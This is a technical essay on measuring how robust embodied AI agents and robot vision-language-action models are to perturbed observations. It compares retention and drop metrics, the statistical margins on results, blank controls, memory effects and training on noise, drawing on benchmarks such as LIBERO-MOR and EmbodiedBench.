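Agent A scores better on retention, and agent B scores better on absolute drop and area. Someone whose house produced noise at a rate of 0.5 would want agent A regardless of these scores, because it completes more tasks at that rate.

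The absolute drop favours weak agents, since an agent that solves 22% of its tasks can't lose more than 22 points. Retention removes that advantage, but it scores a fall from 90% to 45% the same as a fall from 10% to 5%. The area mixes robustness with ordinary ability, although dividing it by S(0) helps (agent A then gets 64% and agent B 85%). The area also depends on the highest noise rate tested. If both agents kept their last measured success rate up to a noise rate of 1, the area would be 51% for agent A and 48% for agent B, and their order would reverse.

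Some evidence suggests that retention carries over to real robots better than raw success does. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot model on five tasks in simulation and on a real arm, under seven conditions. Success in simulation accounted for only about half of the variation in real success (R² = 0.49). Retention, which is each success rate divided by its clean value, differed between simulation and reality by 12.3 percentage points on average. These results come from one model, with 20 real trials per task and condition.

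None of these scores replaces the success rates S(0) and S(r), because a reader can calculate the drop and the retention from the two rates but can't recover either rate from the retention alone.

### Seven robot models and 93,800 runs

LIBERO-MOR, published in November 2026, shows that the scores disagree on real data. Chen and colleagues tested seven VLA models on 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm. They used 22 perturbations in five groups, which affect the camera images, the instruction, the readings of the arm's position, the commands sent to the arm, and the scene. They tested each model on every task with every perturbation at three strengths, using five random seeds each time. That makes 40 × 22 × 3 × 5 = 13,200 perturbed runs per model. With another 200 clean runs per model, the total for all seven models is 93,800.

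The last column of the table is recalculated from the published averages for the five groups, with each group weighted equally. All figures are percentages, except the drop, which is in percentage points.

| Model | Clean success | Success when perturbed | Drop | Retention | Retention, groups weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 62.7 | 34.3 | 64.6 | 68.4 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 59.5 | 36.0 | 62.3 | 63.2 |
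| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 57.4 | 37.6 | 60.4 | 61.8 |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0 | 49.7 | 45.3 | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| CogACT | 94.0 | 58.3 | 35.7 | 62.1 | 63.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 48.6 | 43.9 | 52.6 | 54.3 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 50.2 | 56.0 |

AVA-VLA and CogACT score almost the same on clean tasks, but CogACT scores nearly nine points higher under perturbation and moves from fifth place to third. The rest of the order changes little. UniVLA has the lowest retention of the seven models, but two others have larger absolute drops because they started from higher clean scores.

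The overall average also depends on the mix of perturbations. Ten of the 22 affect the camera images and two affect the scene, so image perturbations carry five times the weight of scene perturbations. UniVLA is especially weak on damaged images, and its retention rises from last place to fifth when each group has equal weight. Chen and colleagues point out that a robot with frequent communication delays would need a different weighting from one with a poor camera.

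### How much of a gap is chance

Without noise, EMMA solved 82% of ALFWorld's 134 unseen tasks. If the tasks are a random sample, the standard error of a success rate p measured on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 134), or about 0.033. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 6.5 percentage points either way. On another 134 tasks of the same kind, the agent could easily score 77% or 87%.

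A drop has a wider margin than a single score because it combines two measurements. Suppose noise reduces the number of tasks an agent solves from 110 to 94, or from 82% to 70%. The margins of the two scores are about 6.5 and 7.8 points, so the 12-point drop has a margin of √(6.5² + 7.8²), or about 10 points. Comparing two agents' drops combines four measurements, and if each drop has a margin of 10 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 14.

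Retention is very unreliable for weak agents. InstructBLIP, for example, solved 22% of the unseen tasks, or about 29. If noise cut that to 22 tasks, its retention would be 76%, but the 95% range would run from about 46% to 125%.

Testers can narrow these margins with paired runs, in which the agent attempts the same tasks from the same starting positions with and without noise. They then count the tasks whose outcome changed. In the example with 110 and 94 solved tasks, suppose that 20 tasks went from success to failure and four from failure to success. If b and c are those two counts, the standard error of the drop is

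√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

This gives a margin of 6.9 points instead of 10. If the noise had no effect, a changed task would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4 would occur only about 0.15% of the time.

Pairing helps because a hard task tends to be hard in both runs. It helps less when an agent behaves differently from run to run even without noise. If the outcomes of the two runs in the example were unrelated, about 50 tasks would change outcome, and the margin would be back at 10 points. Repeating the whole test several times averages out this variation, but it doesn't show whether those 134 tasks are typical of household work.

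Chen and colleagues paired their runs by task, seed and starting state. They measured success at each strength of each perturbation over 200 runs, which gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points when success is near 60%. That is far more precise than Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's grid game, which had five episodes per data point, so one episode changed the success rate by 20 percentage points. But each model's 200 clean runs serve as the reference for all 66 combinations of perturbation and strength, so if those runs went unusually well by chance, all 66 retention figures are too low. The 13,200 perturbed runs also share 40 tasks and 200 starting positions, so they contain less information than 13,200 independent runs would.

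AVA-VLA and CogACT differ by one point on clean tasks, which is two runs out of 200. It is safer to conclude that the clean test couldn't distinguish the models than that perturbation reversed their order.

### Occlusion and typing errors

Occlusion, the most damaging perturbation in LIBERO-MOR, covered 10%, 20% or 40% of the image with a random polygon. Retention under occlusion ranged from 23% to 44% across the seven models and averaged 33%. The typing-error perturbation deleted, inserted or substituted each character in the instruction with a probability of 3%, 10% or 24%. The table gives percentage success rates for five of the models.

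| Model | Clean | 10% covered | 20% covered | 40% covered | 3% typing errors | 10% typing errors | 24% typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97 | 62 | 45 | 21.5 | 71.5 | 64.5 | 57.5 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 52 | 42 | 19 | 62 | 44 | 24.5 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95 | 57 | 41.5 | 20.5 | 61 | 56 | 42.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 41.5 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 66.5 | 61 | 58 |
| UniVLA | 79 | 28 | 18 | 8 | 52.5 | 37.5 | 32.5 |

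The average of 33% doesn't show how steeply success falls as the polygon grows. π0.5 keeps 64% of its clean success when the polygon covers a tenth of the image and 22% when it covers two fifths.

When the rate of typing errors rises from 3% to 24%, OpenVLA-OFT loses only 8.5 points, while TBD-VLA loses 37.5. At 24%, a five-letter word stays intact only about a quarter of the time, so OpenVLA-OFT either handles misspelt instructions very well or relies little on the instructions.

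### The loss at the mildest setting

Some curves in LIBERO-MOR have an odd shape, with mild corruption lowering the success rate about as much as severe corruption. π0.5 solves 97% of the clean tasks. It solves 74.5% when the images are saved as JPEG files at quality 90, though most people couldn't tell these from the originals. It solves 74% with a 10% change in brightness and 74.5% with a drastic 75% change. The weakest and strongest shadows both give 74%.

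Even at its mildest setting, each of the 22 perturbations lowers π0.5's score by at least 21 points, and 18 of them leave it between 68.5% and 76%. There is little reason to expect faint image noise, a slightly wrong reading of the arm's joints and an occasional lost command to do the same amount of harm. Other models show the same pattern. TBD-VLA's score falls from 95.5% to 65.5% with the mildest motion blur, then barely changes as the blur increases, reaching 64.5% at the strongest setting.

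π0.5 solved 75.5% of the tasks with one irrelevant object on the table, 82% with three and 93% with five. This was the strangest result, because extra objects shouldn't make a task easier.

Robot models may be so fragile that any departure from the training images makes them fail a fifth of the tasks, while larger departures add few further failures. But the software that applies the perturbations could also cause the initial drop if, at every strength setting, it converts the image to another format and back, resets the scene slightly differently or imposes a different time limit. Ten of the 40 tasks are long ones with several stages. A model that failed these in the perturbed runs but solved nearly all the others would score a little under 75%, close to what π0.5 gets. The 93% score with five extra objects doesn't fit that explanation, unless the problem didn't affect those runs. Chen and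 colleagues report a single time limit of 220 steps for all runs.

Results in *LIBERO plus* make general fragility less likely. *LIBERO plus* tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT that, like the one in LIBERO-MOR, was trained on all four groups of LIBERO tasks together. Changes in lighting lowered its success rate from 97.6% to 91.6%. In LIBERO-MOR, the mildest change in brightness lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 92.5% to 68.5%. The two tests alter the light in different ways, but the loss in LIBERO-MOR is four times as large and still needs an explanation.

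A zero-strength run would show whether the mild perturbations or the perturbation software caused the loss. The tester sends every observation through the complete software with the strength set to zero, so that the noise has no amplitude, the mask covers nothing and no extra objects appear. If π0.5 still solves about 97% of the tasks, the perturbations caused the loss, and if it solves about 74%, the software did. Chen and colleagues report no such run.

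The result of the zero-strength run would also affect the scores. At 40% occlusion, π0.5 solves 21.5% of the tasks, which is 22% of its clean success. If the zero-strength run came out at 74.5%, the proper retention would be 21.5% divided by 74.5%, or 29%. The same check would be easy to run in ALFWorld, where a tester could crop each image to its full size and replace no tokens.

### When an agent ignores what the tester damages

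An agent that ignores an input channel, such as the instruction or one of its cameras, performs just as well when a tester corrupts that channel. Its retention is 100%, the same as for an agent that reads the corrupted channel perfectly, so the scores don't show whether an agent is robust or just ignores the channel.

*LIBERO plus* shows how a good robustness score can mislead. It changed seven things, including the camera position, the lighting and the wording of the instruction, and measured the effect on ten VLA models. Rewording the instruction lowered success by 25 percentage points on average, the second smallest drop of the seven, while moving the camera lowered it by 62. OpenVLA-OFT seemed to understand language particularly well, since rewording lowered its success rate only from 97.1% to 81.5%.

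The models were then tested with an empty instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before in tasks where the arm picks up a grocery item and puts it in a basket, and much worse only in the long tasks. In the next test, the instruction named a different object in the same scene, so that "pick up the alphabet soup" became "pick up the tomato sauce", and the success test was changed to match. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually still picked up the soup. The models had learned which movement goes with which scene, and rewording did little harm because the words already had little influence.

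LIBERO-MOR, however, suggests that OpenVLA-OFT does not ignore its instructions entirely. When Chen and colleagues added one irrelevant clause to the instruction and left the original wording in place, OpenVLA-OFT's success fell to 0.5%. AVA-VLA's fell to 1.5%, while the other five models kept roughly 60% to 73% of their clean success. Perhaps OpenVLA-OFT makes little use of an instruction's meaning but still depends on its having a familiar form. The two studies used differently trained versions of the model, which may explain part of the difference in their results.

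Morgan and colleagues damaged instructions in four graded ways. They compared π0.5 with ACT, a much smaller model trained only on the benchmark's demonstrations. The table gives the average change in π0.5's success on two-armed tasks, relative to its success with undamaged instructions.

| Instruction | Change in success |
|---|---|
| Same meaning in other words | −63.6% |
| None | −72.2% |
| Instruction for another task | −87.8% |
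| Random English words | −91.2% |

ACT hardly reacted to any of the four. Paraphrasing changed its success by less than 1%, and Morgan and colleagues suspect that it ignores language. ACT would easily beat π0.5 on a chart of language robustness. It also solved more tasks without perturbation (44.5% against 12.6% with two arms), so ignoring the instruction evidently did it little harm. The benchmark's tasks involve different objects, so a picture of a pot or a drawer may be enough to identify the task.

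Random words hurt π0.5's performance more than having no words did. Token replacement also replaces correct words with wrong ones, so it too could make an agent do worse than it would with no text. A run without text therefore doesn't show the lowest score that noise can produce.

π0.5 had low clean success with two arms, so small changes in the number of tasks it solves produce large relative changes. Morgan and colleagues give its loss from paraphrasing as 24.0% in one place and 63.6% in another. The first figure is apparently in percentage points and the second relative to clean success.

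### Household tasks that need no pictures

It is just as possible for a model to be insensitive to images. *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models that accept both images and text on 1,128 tasks in four simulated environments, and ran two of the models again without images. Two of the environments involve household tasks with high-level commands such as "find an apple". One of these, EB-ALFRED, comes from the same collection of tasks as ALFWorld. The table gives success rates in per cent, each from 300 tasks.

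| Model | EB-ALFRED, with images | EB-ALFRED, without | EB-Habitat, with images | EB-Habitat, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 58.0 | 59.0 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.0 | 31.3 | 32.7 | 36.7 |

Each figure has a margin of error of more than five points, so the differences for GPT-4o could be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini did better without images in both environments. Even on the 50 EB-ALFRED tasks that describe an object by its colour or shape, GPT-4o solved 52% without images and 46% with them.

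The agents could manage without pictures because they received a lot of text. The prompt lists the available actions, and after a failed action the simulator returns a message with a possible reason. The action "find an apple" also takes the agent to the apple, so the agent doesn't have to look for it in the picture. If a tester cropped GPT-4o's images in EB-ALFRED, the model's retention would probably be close to 100%, but that would show nothing about its vision.

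Images did matter for some tasks. On EB-Habitat's 50 longest tasks, GPT-4o's score fell from 64% to 36% without images. In the other two environments, where the model has to steer a robot or an arm with small movements, performance dropped by 40% to 70%.

Tupini, Liden and colleagues (2026) argue in *AsgardBench* that agents without images can compete in ALFWorld and EmbodiedBench because detailed error messages substitute for images. They built 108 household tasks in which the right actions depend on what the agent sees. For example, an agent that has to serve coffee and then put the mug away may find the mug clean, dirty or already full, and the sink empty or cluttered. The only feedback on each action is whether it succeeded. All but the weakest models more than doubled their success rate when they received images.

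Microsoft's *AsgardBench*, a summary of the project, reports that all the models scored higher in a version with detailed error messages, but that the strongest models with images still beat agents that had the messages and no images. An image test in AsgardBench would therefore be more informative about vision than the same test in EB-ALFRED.

### The text shortcut in visual ALFWorld

ALFWorld can supply an image and a text description of the same scene at every step, and some researchers gave their VLM agents both. In *GTR*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) read the reasoning that such agents wrote before each action and noticed that the agents relied heavily on the description and neglected the image. They therefore removed the description, leaving the agent with the image, the instruction and a record of its past actions.

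Scores were much lower without the text. An agent trained with RL4VLM solved 22% of the tasks with both inputs and 4% with images only. A similar agent that had only learned from examples solved 18% with both and 6% with images only. The scores with both inputs come from earlier work with a somewhat different set-up, so the comparison is rough, but a loss of that size fits what Wei and colleagues saw in the written reasoning.

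Wei and colleagues kept the version without text in their later work on GTR-Turbo for the same reason. It is also the right version for a cropping test, because an agent given a correct list of the objects in front of it can read "apple 1" however badly the tester crops the picture. EMAC+ may have had the same advantage from the text feedback to its planner.

### What a blank control can and can't show

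A blank control, which removes the observation entirely, helps distinguish an agent that is robust to noise from one that doesn't use the observation. If the agent succeeds about as often with a blank observation as with a clean one, as GPT-4o does in EB-ALFRED, keeping most of its success rate under noise is not evidence of robustness. If it succeeds much less often with a blank observation, it needs the observation, and success under noise means it got useful information from the damaged version.

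*LIBERO plus* used this control after several models had coped well with changes in lighting. With all cameras black, success fell almost to zero, so the models depended on their images. When only the outside camera was black and the robot's wrist camera still worked, three of the models solved 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the tasks. The models had coped with the lighting changes partly because the wrist camera's close view changes less with the light.

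A small drop in score in a blank control doesn't prove that the agent ignores the blanked channel. The agent may use the channel when it is available and switch to another source when it isn't. GiGPO-7B, for example, did well in ALFWorld with empty observations as long as its list of possible actions was correct. A tester who emptied only the observations could have wrongly concluded that the agent needed no information about the room.

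A large loss can also mislead. Most training sets contain nothing like a black image, so an agent may fail because the input is unfamiliar rather than because information is missing. One remedy is to substitute a normal observation from another episode, which looks familiar but is unrelated to the current scene. However, this introduces false information, which can do more harm than no information, as it did when π0.5 was given instructions for other tasks.

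The control also doesn't show how the agent uses the observation. Suppose a robot arm always picks up the soup unless the instruction clearly asks for something else. With an empty instruction, it still succeeds at every soup task, just like an arm that never reads its instructions. Only a test that changes the goal, like the one with the tomato sauce, can distinguish the two. A blank image also doesn't show which part of the picture mattered. Finding that out takes separate masks, like those in *LIBERO-VPro*.

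Neither the EMMA paper nor the EMAC+ paper reports a blank control. EMMA's result would be fairly predictable. EMMA has no record of earlier steps, so with a black image its input would be the same at every step. Unless it picked commands partly at random, it would repeat one command until the episode ended and solve nothing. EMMA must therefore have used the cropped images to solve tasks, but it may have needed very little from them, such as which receptacle it was facing and whether its hand was empty. Reflexion's result is harder to predict, because its record of earlier steps and its retries could both help when the text is blank.

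## How perturbations act over a whole episode

An embodied agent has to continue from wherever its mistake left it, whereas an image classifier's error on one photograph doesn't affect the next. The agent can also look at the same thing again. If noise turns "mug 1" into "fork 1" in the description of a counter, an ALFWorld agent looking for a mug leaves to search the cabinets, and its next observations are all of the wrong places. If it returns to the counter later, it may read the description correctly.

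How much a mistake matters depends on whether the agent can undo it. Suppose each step of a 20-step task has a 3% chance of an error. If any error ruins the task, the agent succeeds only 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). If each error only adds two steps, the agent takes 1.2 extra steps on average and usually still finishes. The agent can undo most mistakes in ALFWorld. For example, an agent that picks up a cup instead of a mug has to put the cup down before it can take anything else, but it can still finish the task.

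### What remains after the noise stops

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured the lasting effect of a disturbance on a simulated robot arm. They disturbed the VLA model OpenVLA-OFT for about two seconds, removed the disturbance, and let the model continue with the same number of steps left in every condition. The table gives the percentage of episodes the model still completed.

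| Disturbance | Long tasks | Shorter tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Patch of random pixels on the images | 96 | 93 |
| Errors in the arm's movements, in a new direction each time | 90 | 93 |
| The same size of error, always in one direction | 87 | 85 |
| Patch computed to mislead the model | 36 | 39 |

The random disturbances did little lasting harm. Even after the computed patch was applied, no object left the workspace, and every failed episode ended because the robot ran out of steps.

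Errors in one direction did slightly more harm than errors in changing directions. The difference was two episodes out of 69 on the long tasks and seven out of 89 on the others. One reason could be that errors in changing directions partly cancel out. Five equal errors in unrelated directions typically add up to about 2.2 (√5) times the size of one error, while five in the same direction add up to five times. The robot also corrects its course, which reduces both totals.

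### Redrawn and fixed noise

A tester can apply new noise at every step or keep the same noise for the whole episode. Fixed noise in images is like a smudge on the lens, which covers the same part of every picture. In text, fixed noise could replace "mug" with "fork" in every line.

At a token replacement rate of 0.3, "mug 1" survives in 49% of readings. If the noise is redrawn for each reading, the chance that it survives at least one of three is 1 − 0.51³, or 87%. With fixed noise, the second and third readings repeat the first, so the chance stays at 49%. But redrawn noise is harder for an agent that needs several observations and sees each one only once.

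| What the agent needs | Redrawn noise | Fixed noise |
|---|---|---|
| At least one intact reading out of three | 87% | 49% |
| Three intact readings out of three | 12% | 49% |

The second row assumes that fixed noise damages either all three readings or none. With redrawn noise, an agent needs about two readings on average (1/0.49) to get an intact one. Which kind of noise is harder therefore depends on the task and on how many steps the agent can spare.

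The same applies to crops. An apple near the left edge of the picture stays in 61% of crops that remove 30% of the area. If the crop is redrawn each time, the apple appears in at least one of three crops 94% of the time. A fixed crop that removes the apple will remove it again whenever the agent returns to the same viewpoint, but moving the camera can help because the crop then cuts away a different part of the room.

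Looking again helps only if the camera supplies new images. *ActFovea* (2026) describes a safeguard that compares a VLA model's actions with what the camera shows. The safeguard raised the success rate from 76% to 86% when images arrived late. When the camera kept replaying old images, the run ended in a safe stop because there was no new evidence to recover with.

### Which reading should the agent trust?

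An agent with three different readings of the counter can't tell which one is intact. It can discard obvious nonsense such as "a river 1", but if the replacement words come from ALFWorld's own vocabulary, the readings might be "fork 1", "mug 1" and "mug 6", which are all plausible.

Waiting for the same full name to appear twice doesn't help much. "Mug 1" is intact in at least two of three readings about 49% of the time, no more often than in a single reading. Comparing the readings token by token works better, because each of the two tokens is correct in at least two readings 78% of the time, and both are 61% of the time. If false names are drawn at random from the 72 other kinds of object, the same false name appears twice only about 0.4% of the time.

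Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of each explanation as evidence arrives, gives the strength of such a vote. Suppose a mug and a fork are equally likely beforehand, and the agent reads "mug", "fork" and "mug". If each reading gives the correct name with probability 0.7 and any particular false name with probability 0.3/72, the odds in favour of the mug are 0.7 ÷ (0.3/72), or 168 to 1. After only one "mug" and one "fork", the odds are even.

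An LLM agent normally receives its past observations as a growing text log and has no separate component for this calculation. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues that such agents lack a "sufficient statistic of history", a summary that keeps everything in the past relevant to the next decision, and that reasoning over raw text can't replace Bayesian updating. The second claim seems too strong for three short lines, since a capable model can notice that two of them agree. It is more convincing for a long episode, where two readings may be 20 steps apart. The agent may have moved the mug between them, so a different reading could be noise or a real change.

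### How memory helps and harms

EMMA receives only the current image, so it retains nothing from earlier crops, good or bad. If the mug on the table is in view and the agent then turns away, its next input doesn't show where the mug was. It also can't compare different views of the same counter. In *EMAC+*, the component that reads images also works from the current image, but the language-model planner keeps a history of past steps.

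In a prompted LLM agent such as Reflexion, a corrupted line stays in the prompt for the rest of the attempt. If the agent's written reflection repeats the error, the error can reach the next attempt too. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) notes that wrong outputs from software tools often spread into later decisions in this way.

*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) measured how failed actions in an agent's history affect its performance in ALFWorld. It first examined ordinary attempts by the language model Qwen3-8B, which solved 40% of tasks when its history contained no failed actions and 7% when failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text. This comparison alone doesn't show that the history lowered the success rate, because hard tasks cause both more failed actions and more failed attempts.

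The researchers therefore paused attempts partway through and added failed turns to the history without changing the room or the number of steps left. Three failed turns lowered success by 8 to 9 percentage points. Three neutral turns of the same length lowered it by about 6 points, so most of the loss came from the added text. Across all their comparisons, failed turns lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral ones. Deleting one real failed turn raised success by 2 to 2.5 points. Deleting two raised it by 14 to 20 points, but in a different set of attempts.

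The added turns were accurate reports of failed actions, so an agent could in principle learn from them. Corrupted observations contain false statements about the room and may well do more harm, but Wang and colleagues didn't test them.

Visual agents can also retain corrupted images from earlier in an episode. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) tested four VLM agents that follow spoken-style directions through simulated buildings and keep some of their earlier images. They blurred a share of those images, starting with the oldest. The table gives success rates in per cent.

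| Agent | None blurred | 50% blurred | 70% blurred | 90% blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 56 | 50 | 48 | 36 |
| DualVLN | 49 | 44 | 31 | 22 |
| AwareVLN | 58 | 49 | 33 | 16 |
| NaVILA | 50 | 49 | 33 | 14 |

All four agents performed fairly well until about half of the images were blurred. Beyond that, success rates fell quickly for three of them and much less for CorrectNav. The oldest images are probably the least useful, so blurring the same percentage starting with the newest might have lowered success more.

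An agent can also recover by using predictions it made before the images were corrupted. A VLA model typically predicts a series of movements, carries out the first few and then predicts again. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) adapts the model using the movements left over from the previous prediction. The researchers added blur or fog partway through a task and kept it until the end. When the disruption began, the leftover movements still came from a clean image, so the researchers adjusted the model to agree with them, and kept updating it in the same way as the task went on.

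Under the five kinds of damage, this method raised average success from 44% to 53% for the SmolVLA model and from 59% to 66% for GR00T N1.7. The remembered plan had to match the present moment closely, and shifting it by only four movements removed SmolVLA's gain. When the damage was there from the first step, no clean plan existed, and the method made almost no difference. An agent therefore can't use this kind of memory in a test that corrupts every observation from the start, as the ALFWorld noise tests apparently did.

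### A puzzle that became easier with false reports

Noise can also raise an agent's success rate. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) gave language models a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with two sliding bars and two turning levers on a wooden panel. Each part has two positions, and whether it can move depends on the positions of the others. The model isn't given these rules and has to discover them by trying moves. It solves the puzzle if it moves the leftmost lever within 20 steps.

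In the physical version, OpenAI's o1 chose a part, a robot arm tried to move it, and o1 received a new observation, which was a colour image, a colour image with depth, or an exact list of the parts' positions. With images, o1 had to compare successive pictures to tell whether the part had moved. Zenkri and Brock ran ten trials with each kind of observation.

| Observation | Trials solved | Steps needed to reach 80% success | Average share of outcomes misread |
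|---|---|---|---|
| Colour image | 8 of 10 | 11 | 21.7% |
| Colour image with depth | 8 of 10 | Mostly between the other two | 26.8% |
| Exact positions | 8 of 10 | 15 | 4.9% |

They conclude that o1 did best with colour images and worst with exact positions, but the evidence for this ranking is weak. The three success rates are identical, and the difference between 11 and 15 steps depends on when the eighth successful trial happened to finish. The misreadings don't follow the ranking either, since o1 made the most with depth images but was generally slower with them than with plain colour.

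A simple trial-and-error strategy, modelled on how people solve such puzzles, gives a better reason to suspect a problem. Given the exact positions, it solved every trial, reaching 80% in nine steps. The list of exact positions therefore contained enough information, but o1 used it poorly. In four of the ten trials, o1 misjudged what had changed even though its input contained the correct positions.

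To find out whether the misreadings could help, Zenkri and Brock built a text simulation of the puzzle. They used GPT-4o, partly because so many trials with o1 would have cost too much. After each action, GPT-4o received the opposite of the true outcome with a set probability, from 0% to 60% in steps of 10 percentage points. The puzzle didn't change. They ran 30 trials at each probability, 210 in total.

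GPT-4o solved 7 of 30 trials (23.3%) when the reports were true. Success peaked at about 20 of 30, 2.85 times that rate, when 40% of the reports were false, and fell again with more noise. If noise had no effect, a gap this large would appear about 0.2% of the time in a single comparison, and about 1% of the time after allowing for the six noise rates tried, so the gain is unlikely to be chance.

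A yes-or-no report that is wrong 40% of the time carries only about 0.03 bits of information, compared with one bit for a reliable report. GPT-4o did best when each report on its own carried this little information, so it can't have been making good use of the reliable ones.

Zenkri and Brock suggest that the noise broke up repetitive behaviour. When a part won't move, the puzzle doesn't change, so the model receives the same observation and tends to repeat its choices. They counted a loop whenever a sequence of at least three actions occurred twice in a trial. The probability of loops was about 80% without noise and about 26% lower at the noise rate where success peaked. Settings with more loops generally had less success (a correlation of −0.69).

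The explanation is plausible, but part of that correlation comes from the way they counted. A failed trial always lasts 20 steps, while a solved one stops early, leaving less time for loops. Even a player who picked one of the four parts at random at each step would repeat some three-action sequence in roughly three quarters of 20-step trials, but in fewer than a fifth of 10-step trials. Success therefore reduces the number of loops, regardless of whether loops affect success. A fairer test would count loops only in the first ten steps of every trial that lasts at least ten steps.

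Zenkri and Brock call the loops a possible mechanism and warn that the higher score doesn't show better reasoning. Because the simulation used a different model, it can't directly explain the robot results. Both models are well behind the best current ones, and newer models may not get stuck in the same way.

### The grid game

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found a similar pattern in their text grid game, but their evidence is much weaker. The agent has to collect three key fragments and leave through a door, but it sees only the five-by-five block of cells around it. Its prompt includes a short record of recent actions and events, and the agent can look again by spending energy on a wider view for one step.

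When randomly misread cells were the only disturbance, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro won most often at medium noise, while Gemini 3 Flash did worse as noise increased. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that moderate noise may help an agent adapt to uncertainty. But each point on their curves comes from only five episodes. If a model's true success rate is 60% at every noise level, two such points will differ by 40 percentage points or more about a third of the time. The best score will also often fall in the middle by chance, because in a test with five noise levels, three are neither the lowest nor the highest.

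Another test in the study does fit the idea that disruption can free a stuck agent. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the program moved it to a fixed cell every ten steps. This result also comes from five episodes per setting. The study's larger experiment, with 50 episodes for each grid size, can't settle the question because it varied noise together with several other disturbances.

### Telling a faulty baseline from chance

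To rule out chance, a tester can rerun the best-performing noise rate and the clean condition on new episodes. If the noise rate did best by luck, its advantage will usually shrink or disappear.

If the gain remains, the clean agent probably has a fault that the noise happens to offset. The tester can check this by varying the agent's actions without damaging its observations, for example by replacing one action in twenty with a random one or blocking any sequence that has just failed. If the clean agent then does as well as the noisy one, the noise was only breaking loops. Comparing the clean agent with a simple fixed strategy, as in the lockbox study, shows whether its score was unusually low.

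An agent's tendency to get stuck on unperturbed inputs inflates its robustness score. If a perturbation makes the agent fail ten tasks it used to complete, because it can't see properly, but complete ten it used to fail, because it no longer gets stuck, its retention is 100%.

Noise may have helped EMMA escape loops. A failed command leaves the picture unchanged, so EMMA could get stuck repeating that command, as it would with a black image. Redrawing the crop changes the picture and may lead to a different command, while a fixed crop leaves the picture the same. Reflexion has less to gain from noise because its history grows after every failed action, which already changes its input. Running EMMA with redrawn and fixed crops at the same rate, and counting repeated commands in both, would help show how much of its success under noise came from escaping loops.

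## Whether results carry over to other noise and to real robots

A good score under random crops would be more useful if it also predicted how well a robot handles real faults, such as a dirty lens, a blocked camera or a failed object detector. So far, results for one kind of corruption have mostly been poor predictors of results for another, unless the two are very similar.

### Seventeen perturbations of the same tasks

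*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu et al., 2025) tested VLA models on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, under 17 perturbations in four channels. Five change the commands sent to the arm, for example by adding a constant offset. Six change the camera images. Three change the surroundings by altering the lighting, adding irrelevant objects or pushing the arm, and three reword the instruction or add distracting text.

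Success rates varied greatly even among image perturbations. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by two models, and by one of them combined with BYOVLA, an existing method for making VLA models more robust to visual changes. Without perturbation, π0 solves 96% of the tasks.

| Image perturbation | π0 | π0 with BYOVLA | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight blur | 93.7 | 95.2 | 59.3 |
| Shift by up to 15% | 74.6 | 70.4 | 42.9 |
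| Rotation by up to 20° | 73.3 | 77.7 | 22.3 |
| Colour changes | 61.7 | 54.2 | 31.0 |
| Strong pixel noise | 51.4 | 58.7 | 0.8 |
| Dead pixels (a tenth of the image) | 20.8 | 43.1 | 21.6 |

π0 looks robust if tested only with blur and fragile if tested only with dead pixels. But the perturbations rank in nearly the same order of difficulty for the two models, so results for one model give some idea of which perturbations will be hard for another.

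BYOVLA finds irrelevant parts of the image that influence the model and paints over them. It helped π0 a lot with dead pixels but hurt it with colour changes and shifts, for an average gain of 4.0 percentage points over the six image perturbations. The average change over the other 11 perturbations was zero. Guo and colleagues conclude that visual robustness doesn't carry over to other channels. This is hardly surprising for perturbations of the arm's commands, since repainting an image can't correct them.

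The OpenVLA results are harder to interpret. BYOVLA also raised OpenVLA's success under altered instructions by about seven points on average, although it doesn't change the instructions. BYOVLA may have made the model better at the tasks in general, but the detailed results include no clean run to check this against.

### How training on noise works

Robot models usually learn from demonstrations, which pair an observation o with the right action a*. Let L measure how far the action of the model π is from a*. Training on noise adds a damaged copy of each observation:

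loss = L(π(o), a*) + λ L(π(N(o)), a*).

N is the perturbation, and λ sets the weight of the damaged copy. The right action is the same in both terms because the perturbation doesn't change the world.

A later test with the same N is easier for such a model because it was trained on that kind of input. The random draws differ, so the model can't have memorised the test images, but it has learned what to ignore. For example, after training with dead pixels it can ignore isolated black and white dots, but that doesn't help it locate an apple that a crop has moved.

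The training method of Guo and colleagues combines two kinds of noise. It adds small errors to the demonstrated actions, calculated to do the most harm, and it perturbs the inputs. At each step, it picks the input perturbation i with the highest value of

rᵢ + √(ln n / nᵢ).

Here rᵢ is how much perturbation i has recently raised the loss (on a standardised scale), n is the number of steps so far, and nᵢ is how often the method has picked perturbation i. After 1,000 steps, a perturbation used ten times gets a bonus of 0.83, and one used 500 times gets 0.12. The method therefore concentrates on the most harmful perturbations but still tries the others occasionally.

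The next table averages the published success rates within each channel, in per cent.

| Extra training for π0 | Clean | Arm commands | Images | Surroundings | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 44.5 | 62.6 | 74.8 | 80.9 |
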